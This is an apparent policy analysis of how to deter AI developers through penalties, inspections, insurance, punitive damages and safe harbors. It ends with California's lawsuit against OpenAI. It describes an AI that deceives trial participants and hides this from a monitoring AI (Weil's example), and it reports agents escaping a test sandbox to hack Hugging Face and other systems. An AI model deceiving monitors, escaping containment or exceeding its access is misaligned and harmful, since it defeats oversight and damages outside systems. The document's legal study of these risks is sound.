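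In the year after an additional fine on one mill, the violation rate among all mills in the state fell by about two-thirds. Unfined mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, apparently because the fine convinced them that the regulator was serious. In the second year, the estimated reduction across all mills was only about 27 percent and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect.

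A 1 percent larger fine was associated with only 0.11 percent fewer violations. If that relationship held for larger changes, doubling a fine would reduce violations by about 7 percent.

Even if the attorney general were certain to catch every violation, California's $1 million cap would be too low to outweigh a $600 million saving. The mills were learning how likely they were to pay, and perhaps that the next fine would be larger. A developer that sees a competitor pay $1 million may also conclude that the state will catch it, but it knows that it can't owe more than that for a violation.

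The result is more useful for duties that cost little to obey, such as publishing a framework or filing a routine report on time. There are only a few frontier developers, so all of them would notice the first fine, and a state that imposed one early might get much better compliance with these duties. The effect might wear off within two years unless the state kept enforcing the law.

The two-thirds figure is uncertain. It rests on 24 fines, and a state that starts fining mills may have become stricter in other ways that the study did not measure. The mills also reported their own discharges, although Shimshack and Ward found no sign that they reported differently when an inspector was present. But checking whether an AI developer's hacking test was good enough is harder than comparing a mill's discharge with a legal limit.

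### Inspecting workplaces at random

Inspections can also change what companies do. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces randomly selected for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that were not. Injury rates fell 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95 percent confidence interval, 2.1 to 17.7 percent), and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put companies out of business.

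The study is less of an experiment than its title implies. The researchers did not know which workplaces were in the pool inspectors drew from, so they built a comparison group by matching companies on industry, region and other features. For this reason the Department of Labor's review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, calls the design nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence as moderate.

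The same three researchers later studied a true lottery, which federal officials used to choose which of 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that serious injuries fell by 3 percent at the workplaces the lottery chose, and by 4 percent at those that inspectors visited. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a result this strong about 7 percent of the time. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel 2023), the published version of the study, reports a 9 percent reduction over five years. The lower estimate does not adjust for inspectors later visiting about a quarter of the workplaces the lottery had not chosen, which probably explains part of the difference.

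An inspection in the federal program cost the government about $3,400, so inspections are good value even by the lower estimate. It would also be far easier to inspect every AI developer than every workplace. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) notes that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and its state partners can visit fewer than 1 percent of about 8 million workplaces. An AI regulator could keep a permanent team at each frontier developer.

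None of this research measures how well a large penalty deters a catastrophe. An inspector can point out a hazard and threaten a fine on the same visit, and the studies don't separate the effects of the two. They also count injuries, which are common. If each of five developers had a 1 percent chance each year of causing a catastrophe, one would occur every 20 years on average, and it would take thousands of years of data to detect a 9 percent reduction. A regulator could count near misses instead, but a company may get better at preventing small incidents without getting better at preventing large ones.

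### Taking back the gains

The simplest supplement is a higher maximum. For the developer in the table, a cap of 10 percent of turnover would be $3 billion, or $1.5 billion on average if half of violations are detected. That average is enough to make the developer buy the safeguard, but it is less than the $2.6 billion it could gain in the race. Without a cap, a court could base the penalty on the gain, though the developer's assets and the constitutional ban on excessive fines would still limit the amount.

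Courts could also make the developer surrender its profits from the violation, as the Securities and Exchange Commission already does with illegal gains in financial markets. The amount would then rise with the profit from being first, which legislators can't know when they write the law. As with the EPA's penalties, the court would have to add a further amount because some violations go undetected. It would also have to separate the profit that came from the early release from what the developer would have earned anyway, which accountants could dispute for years.

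A regulator could also penalize a developer by delaying its next release. Suppose a developer got its model to market two months early by skipping a safeguard. If the regulator catches half of such cases, a delay of more than four months would mean that developers who skip safeguards lose time on average. A company would find it hard to pass the loss on to investors without their noticing, and it couldn't avoid the delay by raising more capital. The public would have to wait for a useful model, though, and a less careful rival might take the lead in the meantime.

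The most severe penalty is losing permission to operate. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed that AI companies worth at least $1 billion get a charter from Congress and have it reapproved every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her plan is a framework that has not yet been introduced as a bill. If losing its charter would cost a developer $50 billion, even a 2 percent chance of losing it would have an expected cost of $1 billion.

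A threat to shut down a developer's services may not be believable. Hospitals, banks and the military might depend on them, and officials would probably look for a reason to keep them running. A developer that expected this would discount the threat heavily. A threat to suspend permission to release new models, while leaving older and safer ones available, is less drastic and so easier to believe.

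### Making executives personally liable

Normally it makes little difference whether the state fines a company or its employee, because they can shift the cost between them by contract. Polinsky and Shavell identify an exception when the employee, like the executive with the $20 million bonus, could cause more harm than she could pay for. The company can cut her pay or dismiss her, but it can't take more money than she has, so the threat of prison may control her better than her contract can.

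Prison is expensive for the state and terrible for the prisoner, which is why Polinsky and Shavell generally recommend using fines first. If everyone obeys a fault-based rule, nobody goes to prison, so the threat causes very little expense or suffering. But courts make mistakes. If they wrongly penalized one careful executive in five, sensible people would refuse the job, and those who took it might be the least worried about risk. Criminal liability therefore makes more sense for clear misconduct, such as defying a shutdown order or hiding an incident, than for choosing a limit of 90 percent instead of 50.

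Lawmakers have mostly proposed a narrower form, in which an executive vouches for what the company tells the government. RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings. Jayapal's framework would require executives to sign safety and compliance certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury. Evidence from the paper mills weakly supports this approach. Mill employees faced criminal penalties, including jail, for deliberately false reports, and Shimshack and Ward found no evidence of strategic misreporting. The mills might have reported honestly without those penalties, though.

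A certificate's usefulness depends on what the executive must certify. An executive who sincerely believes that 90 percent is a safe limit does not commit perjury by saying so, and one who fears prison may avoid hearing from researchers who disagree. The law could instead require executives to certify specific facts, such as that the company has run the required tests and that they have read and answered every written objection from its safety staff.

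### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make a developer pay for risk before any harm occurs. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, law professor Weil (2024) proposes that developers carry liability insurance in amounts that grow with their models' dangerous capabilities. A company could not deploy a model unless it found an insurer to cover it at an affordable price or raised enough capital to cover itself. Weil argues that this brings in a more cautious decision-maker, which helps when a developer is overconfident.

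An insurer that covered the whole $100 billion catastrophe and could check whether the developer had installed the safeguard could offer a discount of about $1 billion for installing it. The developer would then buy the $600 million safeguard even without a fine. But if the policy covered only $10 billion, the discount would be about $100 million and the developer would skip the safeguard. Coverage would have to exceed $60 billion for the discount to be larger than the cost of the safeguard, and insurers may not sell that much for a kind of accident they have no records of. The insurer would also need the same access to tests and staff as an auditor.

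Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Van der Merwe and colleagues had suggested as a possible model for AI liability. The Act requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance and limits their liability for larger losses, so the public bears the risk of the worst accidents. Weil argues that regulators can require nuclear plants to be safe because engineers know how to make them safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He wants developers or their insurers to bear the largest risks because those are the risks developers most need a reason to reduce.

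### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. His main proposal is to make developers pay for that risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a far larger one.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them, and it hides this from the humans in charge and from another AI system meant to monitor it. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average, which is an expected harm of $2 billion.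 Weil would add that $2 billion as punitive damages, so each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

Existing law makes such an award unlikely. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to let them greatly exceed the compensation. Here they are 200 times as large. Weil says state courts could change these rules, but he prefers legislation because developers need to know about the liability before they act. He acknowledges that juries would struggle to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that didn't happen. He thinks regulators face the same problem with less information, since the jury has seen how the system failed.

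The proposal gives victims a strong reason to sue, so it depends less on an attorney general's budget than a civil penalty does. But it still requires a victim, so the worm that stopped on the first outside machine before damaging anything would lead to no punitive damages, even though it may have come just as close to disaster as the clinical trial did.

The award may also be too small. A $2 billion payment makes the developer bear the full expected harm only if every such deployment ends in a lawsuit like this one. If one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200 million, so the award would have to be $20 billion. If one in fifty does, it would have to be $100 billion, and a developer with $50 billion couldn't pay. Weil accepts that his approach works poorly if these smaller warning accidents are unlikely.

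The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has proposed a model bill under which penalties would come even later. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable, and let attorneys general seek civil penalties, once a model had caused catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. This would be a serious deterrent to risking a $2 billion accident, but the penalties would add little deterrence against a $100 billion one, because damages alone would already take everything the developer had.

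Companies might also respond to Weil's proposal by preventing only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. The developer of the clinical trial system could train it never to deceive patients but leave it just as willing to deceive its monitors about anything else. Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that developers could prevent such accidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He would therefore base the award largely on how closely the accident is linked to the catastrophe, so that developers would save the most by fixing faults that could cause both. A jury would then have to estimate the strength of that link as well as the risk of catastrophe.

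## Compliance defenses and safe harbors

A compliance defense, or safe harbor, fully or partly protects a company from sanctions if it met a stated standard, such as passing an audit. The weakest kind lets a court consider the audit, and the strongest keeps the case out of court.

Suppose an independent verifier examines and certifies the model with the 90 percent limit in March. In June a researcher at the company shows that a cheap new software tool lets the model complete attacks that it failed in March. She sends her managers a memo recommending a repair. They don't rerun the test or tell the verifier, and they keep selling the model. The attorney general sues before anyone is hurt.

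### Four strengths of protection

The weakest protection treats compliance as evidence of care. The court considers the audit along with everything else, including the memo. The audit helps the developer defend what it did before June, when a qualified outside verifier had told it that the model was acceptable. It helps much less with what the developer did after June, because the verifier didn't know about the new tool.

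Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care until the state produces evidence that it didn't. The memo would probably be enough evidence, if the state can find it. Some presumptions disappear once there is credible evidence against them, and these change little in an ordinary case because the state has to prove carelessness anyway. They matter more if the law would otherwise make the developer explain why it left out a safeguard.

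With a complete defense, the developer wins by proving that it held a valid certificate. The memo then matters only if the statute makes an exception, such as one for intentional misconduct. Managers who ignored a warning and hoped nothing would go wrong were careless, perhaps reckless, but they probably didn't intend any harm.

Immunity from a class of claims prevents anyone from bringing those claims. A judge would normally dismiss the case at the start, before the state could demand documents, so evidence in the company's files might never come to light. But immunity covers only the claims that the statute names. A company immune from lawsuits over injuries could still owe a penalty for creating a risk.

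The legal effect of the audit influences whether the managers act on the memo's warning. Suppose the repair costs $30 million, the penalty for ignoring the warning is $100 million, and the state learns of half of all ignored warnings. If courts treat the audit as evidence and penalize 80 percent of the developers the state sues, ignoring the warning costs $40 million on average, so the developer makes the repair. If a presumption lowers that share to 50 percent, the average cost falls to $25 million and the developer ignores the warning. Under a complete defense or immunity from penalties, the developer would pay nothing for ignoring the warning, so avoiding a penalty would not be a reason to make even a $1 million repair.

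### How California's SB 813 lost its shield

California considered three of these four strengths in a single bill, SB 813. The bill began in 2025 as a proposal about how long occupational therapists must keep clients' records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, then replaced its text with a plan for private organizations to certify AI models and applications.

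The March 2025 version of SB 813 made certification a complete defense against claims for personal injury or property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity". The defense would have protected both the developer and businesses that used the certified product. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems with certified software for self-driving cars but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer. The committee added that such companies would have a reason not to look for dangers, so that nobody could show they had caused harm intentionally.

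McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption, for developers only, that they had taken reasonable care. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that a plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. This looks like a presumption that disappears easily. The researcher's memo would have defeated it, and the court would then have decided the case in the ordinary way.

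A later rewrite also dropped the presumption. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, along with a companion law, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verifiers. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to meet a standard does not in itself make anyone liable.

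Two details of that sentence limit its value to a developer. It makes the fact that an audit took place relevant but doesn't mention whether the developer passed, which a court would surely want to know. It also covers only lawsuits alleging that an AI system "caused harm", so it does not clearly apply to a penalty case in which nobody was hurt, though a judge could still admit the audit under the ordinary rules of evidence. The two earlier versions were also limited to injury and property claims, so even the stronger one would not have stopped the state from penalizing risk alone.

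### What other laws protect

The vetoed SB 1047 also treated compliance as evidence. A court could have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol, how it compared with rivals' protocols, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how well and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed risk. The bill made all of these factors "relevant but not conclusive". The last would have counted heavily against managers who ignored the memo. The developer would also have had to send the attorney general a yearly statement assessing the risk that its protocol, even if followed, would not prevent a catastrophe. An honest statement would have made it hard to argue that following the protocol was a complete defense.

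California's current law, SB 53, has no general compliance defense. The law requires a developer to follow the framework, so a developer that does hasn't broken that part of the law. The exception for good-faith statements protects what a company says about catastrophic risk, if the statement was honest and reasonable at the time, but not what the company does. The exception would probably apply if the developer announced in April that outside experts had found its model acceptable. If it repeated the claim in July without mentioning the memo, the statement would no longer be reasonable.

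SB 53 also contains a complete defense for the duty to report incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule as an adequate substitute for the state's own. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule, and does so, has met the state requirement. This avoids duplicate reports but doesn't excuse any dangerous conduct.

Illinois's SB 315 has the same exception for good-faith statements. It also requires an annual audit. Completing the audit does not earn a company legal protection, but a clean report would be useful evidence that the company had followed its framework.

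The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives developers no compliance defense. A favorable assessment from a licensed verifier would not protect a company from penalties for violating its other duties, or from an emergency order. The bill has only a good-faith exception for statements in the reports developers publish about new models.

Verifiers would get far more protection than developers. The U.S. House bill would make a licensed verifier immune from all claims for loss resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. It does not cover property damage, so a factory owner whose plant burned down could not sue a verifier even if it had knowingly lied. Victims who can sue would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They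 could not demand documents until the verifier had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

Some liability protection for verifiers is reasonable, because a firm with a few dozen employees can't insure itself against a $100 billion catastrophe, and without protection competent firms might all refuse the work. But the bill could limit what a careless verifier owes without also protecting dishonest ones. As drafted, the main penalty a bad verifier faces is losing its licence.

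The EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models two established ways to show that they comply. The weaker is a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but by its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence. The European Commission must also take a provider's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The stronger route is to meet harmonized standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that meets one gets a presumption of conformity, but only for the duties the standard covers. A provider that uses neither route has to show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

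The code would not help the managers who ignored the memo, because it requires companies to update a model's safety report when they have reason to believe that their justification for accepting the model's risks no longer holds. A harmonized standard without this requirement would be weaker than the code, because a developer could ignore the memo and still meet the standard and claim the presumption.

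| Provision | Strength | Does it help after the ignored memo? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Complete defense to injury and property claims | Yes, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Rebuttable presumption in the same claims | Only until the plaintiff produces the memo |
| SB 813, as signed | Evidence | Very little |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Evidence | Very little |
| SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | Exception for honest, reasonable statements | Not for statements repeated after the memo |
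| FRONTIER Act, developers | None, apart from a similar exception | No |
| FRONTIER Act, verifiers | Immunity from claims for loss | Yes, for the verifier |
| EU code of practice | Evidence, and a factor in setting fines | No, because the code requires an update |
| EU harmonized standards | Presumption of conformity | Depends on the standard |

### Why developers might deserve a safe harbor

The most common argument for certification is that it lets a company settle in advance whether its limit is good enough, instead of waiting for a court to decide. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, academics and civil society experts who supported SB 813 in 2025 argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate, and that independent experts could keep standards current.

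A safe harbor can even improve deterrence if courts make many mistakes. Under Polinsky and Shavell's formula, a $1 billion penalty that is certain to be sought deters violations that save up to $600 million, given the 20 percent error rates used earlier. Suppose a presumption for certified developers lowers wrongful penalties to 5 percent but raises wrongful acquittals to 30 percent. The penalty then deters violations that save up to $650 million, but the figure falls to $450 million if wrongful acquittals rise to 50 percent instead. A safe harbor therefore strengthens deterrence only if it lowers the rate of wrongful penalties by more than it raises the rate of wrongful acquittals.

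A safe harbor can also pay for safety work. If passing a demanding audit saves a careful developer $150 million in expected penalties, the developer has a reason to spend up to that amount on passing. And it may encourage openness. Engineers will speak more freely to a verifier if the company expects to gain from the visit, whereas a company that expects everything it discloses to appear in a lawsuit will answer only the questions it has to. (Discounts for self-reporting rely on the same motive.)

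Safe harbors do not always give developers certainty, however, because the standard for earning protection can be as vague as the duty it replaces. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 in 2025 even though the bill would have shielded its members from lawsuits. It complained, among other things, that terms such as "heightened care" and "acceptable mitigation of risk" were unclear.

### Why passing an audit should not settle the matter

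Shavell's reason for combining regulation with liability also counts against making compliance a complete defense. A regulator has to write standards for companies it knows only roughly. Some are more dangerous than average, can take an extra precaution at unusually low cost, or create a danger the standard doesn't mention. Shavell reasons that if meeting the standard protected all of them from liability, none would have a reason to do more. He also argues that failing to meet the standard should not automatically prove negligence, because a company with an unusually safe operation may reasonably do less than the standard requires.

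Suppose a standard costs each of five developers $100 million to meet. Four of them need no further safeguards, but the fifth has a model that is unusually good at hacking, and spending another $600 million on safeguards would prevent $1 billion of expected harm. A penalty for unreasonable risk, imposed in addition to the standard, could persuade the fifth developer to spend the extra money. If complying with the standard were a complete defense against the penalty, that developer would spend only the $100 million. The regulator could instead require the extra safeguards of all five, but the other four would waste a total of $2.4 billion.

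The judiciary committee said a complete defense would lead to a "check-the-box" approach, in which certified developers would have little financial reason to keep looking for new risks. Plaintiffs' lawyers told the committee that courts can already consider compliance with good standards, and that a defense would matter most when the standards were bad. This argument is persuasive against a complete defense, but less so against a modest presumption, which a plaintiff with good evidence can still overcome.

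Standards can also become outdated. Under the 2025 versions of SB 813, a verifier's designation lasted three years, long enough for several new models to appear, though the attorney general could revoke it earlier if new technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete. Verifiers may also be too lenient, and the stronger the legal defense a certificate provides, the more a company gains by finding a lenient one. BSA, a software industry group, opposed SB 813 partly because it thought the bill did too little to ensure that verifiers were competent and credible.

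### Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation shows how a certificate can stay valid after the facts behind it change. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying new planes on its behalf. Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX, whose new software could automatically push the plane's nose down and relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials who most needed to know did not learn of the change.

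A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator test when the 737 MAX's flight-control software activated by mistake, and that he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the software, though a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

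The Boeing 737 MAX was certified when one crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. FAA staff then estimated that without a repair there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but left the certification in place and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Less than five months after the first crash, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

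The comparison with AI is imperfect because Boeing's own employees did much of the certifying, whereas the recent American proposals rely on outside firms. The 737 MAX is also not typical of delegated certification, which has coexisted with an excellent safety record in American aviation. But outside verifiers would depend on the developer for information too, and they would be judging a system that the developer can change later. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensating the families of those who died in Ethiopia. If certification had been a complete defense like the one in the first AI version of SB 813, the families would have had to prove intentional misconduct.

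### Conditions for a safe harbor

A legislature that wants to reward compliance should probably use a rebuttable presumption that protects developers only against penalties. Four conditions would remove most of the danger, and a drafter can check a bill's text for each of them.

A compliance certificate should name the version of the model and the uses that the verifier examined, and its protection should end on a fixed date or when the developer makes a substantial change, whichever comes first. Early versions of SB 813 let each certifier's plan set the duration, and the attorney general could not modify that plan. The FRONTIER Act would require a new assessment at least every six months, and six months would be a sensible maximum for the protection.

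Verifiers and developers should also have a duty to act on new information. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that concludes its earlier approval is no longer valid must tell the government and the developer within seven days. The developer then has seven days to describe its response. But the process starts only when the verifier learns of the problem. The bill requires developers to hand over information when the verifier asks for it, and the verifier in the example would not have known to ask for the memo. A better rule would require the developer to report any result that could change the verifier's conclusion within, say, 72 hours. A developer that failed to report would lose its protection from the day the report was due. One that reported on time and carried out the verifier's interim advice would keep its protection, since otherwise it would have a reason to stay silent.

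A developer that withheld or misrepresented important information when seeking a certificate should be unable to use that certificate as a defense, even if the verifier might have approved the model anyway. The developer should have to prove what it disclosed, because it has the records. The rule needs a limit so that a careful company doesn't lose its whole defense over one forgotten file. It could apply only to information that a careful developer would have recognized as important.

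Finally, the protection should never prevent an injunction or an emergency order. Suppose the managers had sent the memo to the verifier on the day they received it, and the repair took a month. They would not deserve a penalty, but the model would have been just as dangerous during that month. A court should be able to order the company to turn off the hacking tools until the repair was finished.

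## The steps applied to California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over how it tests its models. The case, *People v. OpenAI*, is in San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organizations' computers, but that harm was small compared with the harm Bonta fears. Neither of the two laws he is suing under requires an injured plaintiff.

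### The attack and the danger still to come

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing experimental models in a supposedly isolated environment. Agents running on those models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for other developers. IBTimes UK reports that the attack allegedly lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 as one of the models and described another as more capable and unreleased.

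OpenAI has acknowledged part of the state's account. Bonta alleges the rest in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* but has not yet proved it.

| Subject | What OpenAI has acknowledged or said | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|---|
| The July attack | Its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers | The attack was foreseeable, and OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of an escape |
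| Monitoring | It did not monitor agents in ways its own researchers thought important | It misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight |
| Other incidents | By the state's account, it reported losing control of agents more than 80 times | The known attacks may be a small part of the total |
| The investigation | It has briefed the state several times | It refused to give details of every incident it knew about |

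NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the admission about monitoring and adds that 80 is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

The other incidents in the complaint also involve unauthorized access to computers, not physical injury. Agents allegedly got into code databases, informational websites and Australian government systems, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

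Much of the complaint concerns possible future harm. Bonta warns of attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks, and says OpenAI is developing models far more advanced than those on the market. He argues the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight other states each sued OpenAI in their own state courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe but designed it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The Florida Attorney General has also sued over alleged injuries to users, under the state's consumer protection act and the common law. In such cases a state can present people who say the chatbot hurt them, whereas Bonta has to persuade a judge that a series of computer break-ins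 is evidence of a much larger danger.

### The dispute over the subpoena

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta's office opened its investigation in September. On 1 October, Bonta announced that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena. He alleges that the company has since sent him little beyond public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If he is right, the state still lacks records of the internal discussions that would best show whether managers knew the test environment was unsafe.

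OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state cites in response the break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI's account of the briefings may well be true, but briefings are a poor substitute for documents because the company decides what to include.

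The lawsuit gives Bonta another way to get the records. During discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, his lawyers can question OpenAI's staff under oath, and a judge can punish the company if it refuses to hand over documents. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, sees two possible benefits to the suit: a fuller account of what happened and a court order to improve safeguards. Myrow cautions that the public may learn much less if the case settles before trial.

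Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide inquiry. Bonta accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If he can prove that, it would help explain why so much of the state's information comes from the company's own reports.

### Proving unfair competition

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business act or practice, not just cheating competitors. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* notes that the law was deliberately written in broad language. Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs have had to prove a loss of money or property, but the attorney general can sue without showing one.

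The state's easiest route is probably to prove that OpenAI's conduct was fraudulent. Under this law, the state only has to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that anyone relied on it or lost money. Bonta could compare OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments with its records of what it actually did. OpenAI could reply that its statements were true when it made them, or that they were too general to mislead anyone. A judge can settle that dispute without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

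Winning on this ground would not necessarily make the tests safer, however. OpenAI could stop making misleading promises and keep the same test environment.

To prove that OpenAI acted unlawfully, Bonta has to show that it broke some other law. Federal and California law both make unauthorized access to computers a crime, but those crimes generally require a person to act knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI can argue that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Bonta might answer that the company kept running agents after seeing them escape, if he can prove it. Courts have little experience deciding what a company knows when its software does not follow instructions.

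The word "unfair" comes closest to banning unreasonable risk. California courts have used several tests for it in consumer cases. Under one, they weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Under another, they decide whether the practice violates a policy that the legislature has written into law. Under the first test, Bonta could argue that better isolation would have cost OpenAI much less than the harm it would have prevented. He would face the problems of proof described earlier, but he could cite the break-ins as evidence that the danger was real.

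A judge will decide this claim without a jury. In 2020 the California Supreme Court held that defendants have no right to a jury under the Unfair Competition Law, even when the government seeks civil penalties. The federal right to a civil jury, which restricted the Securities and Exchange Commission in *Jarkesy*, doesn't apply in state courts.

### Proving a public nuisance

A public nuisance is traditionally something like a blocked road or a polluted river. Under California's Civil Code, a nuisance includes anything that is harmful to health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property, and it is public if it affects a considerable number of people at once. Public officials can sue over a public nuisance on behalf of everyone, but a private person can sue only if it injured her in some special way.

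The state has to prove that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial cause of it. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The word "unsafe" matters because OpenAI would rather have the court consider the value of testing as a whole. Suppose its tests produce $500 million of benefits and $100 million of expected harm a year, and isolating them better would cost $20 million and prevent nearly all of the harm. Running the tests without that improvement would be unreasonable, even though their benefits far exceed their expected harm.

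OpenAI can also argue that the attacks are over. Courts have traditionally been wary of treating something as a nuisance before it does harm, unless the harm is nearly certain. Bonta would answer that the nuisance is how the company continues to test dangerous models, and that the break-ins are only evidence of it.

His best precedent is probably a 2017 case about lead paint. A California appeals court held three companies responsible because they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use in homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to pay for removing hazards from houses, which the court distinguished from compensating people the paint had already harmed. A California court can therefore make a company spend money to prevent future injuries. But inspectors could find the paint and doctors understood how it poisoned children, whereas nobody knows whether an escaped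 agent will attack another computer, or which one it would attack.

The public nuisance claim is also difficult because the hacked computers belonged to particular organizations, and wrongs against many private parties do not automatically amount to a public nuisance. Bonta argues that anything connected to the internet could be at risk. An argument that broad might make every company with badly secured software a public nuisance, and a judge may look for a narrower reason to rule for the state. The unfair competition claim is therefore safer than the nuisance claim.

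### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. News reports also describe only two claims. So the state does not appear to be seeking SB 53's own penalties. It could still cite a breach of SB 53 as one of the unlawful acts in its unfair competition claim.

SB 53 is a poor fit for much of what Bonta alleges, because it doesn't ban unreasonable risk or require developers to report most losses of control that injure nobody. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but that would violate SB 53 only if the policies were part of the framework the law requires. Even then, the two sides could disagree about what the framework meant. In February 2026, OpenAI was already disputing a watchdog's accusation that a model release had broken SB 53, as Nolan reported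 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

The older laws also offer better remedies. Both laws in the caption let a court order a company to change its conduct, while SB 53 mentions only civil penalties. Bonta could also seek such an order by enforcing SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law, but the penalty would then be $2,500 per violation instead of up to $1 million.

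He may also have had a political reason. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would leave general state laws in place, so a case based on consumer protection and nuisance law is more likely to survive a new federal statute than one based on SB 53.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen a law the company once opposed. OpenAI made the request in August, before Bonta sued. A developer may prefer a stricter law with clear duties to a broad one whose meaning it learns in court.

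### From $2,500 to $2.5 billion

The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, and Bonta is asking for that amount from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counts 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe at most $200,000. The combined maximum of $400,000 equals about three minutes of OpenAI's reported revenue.

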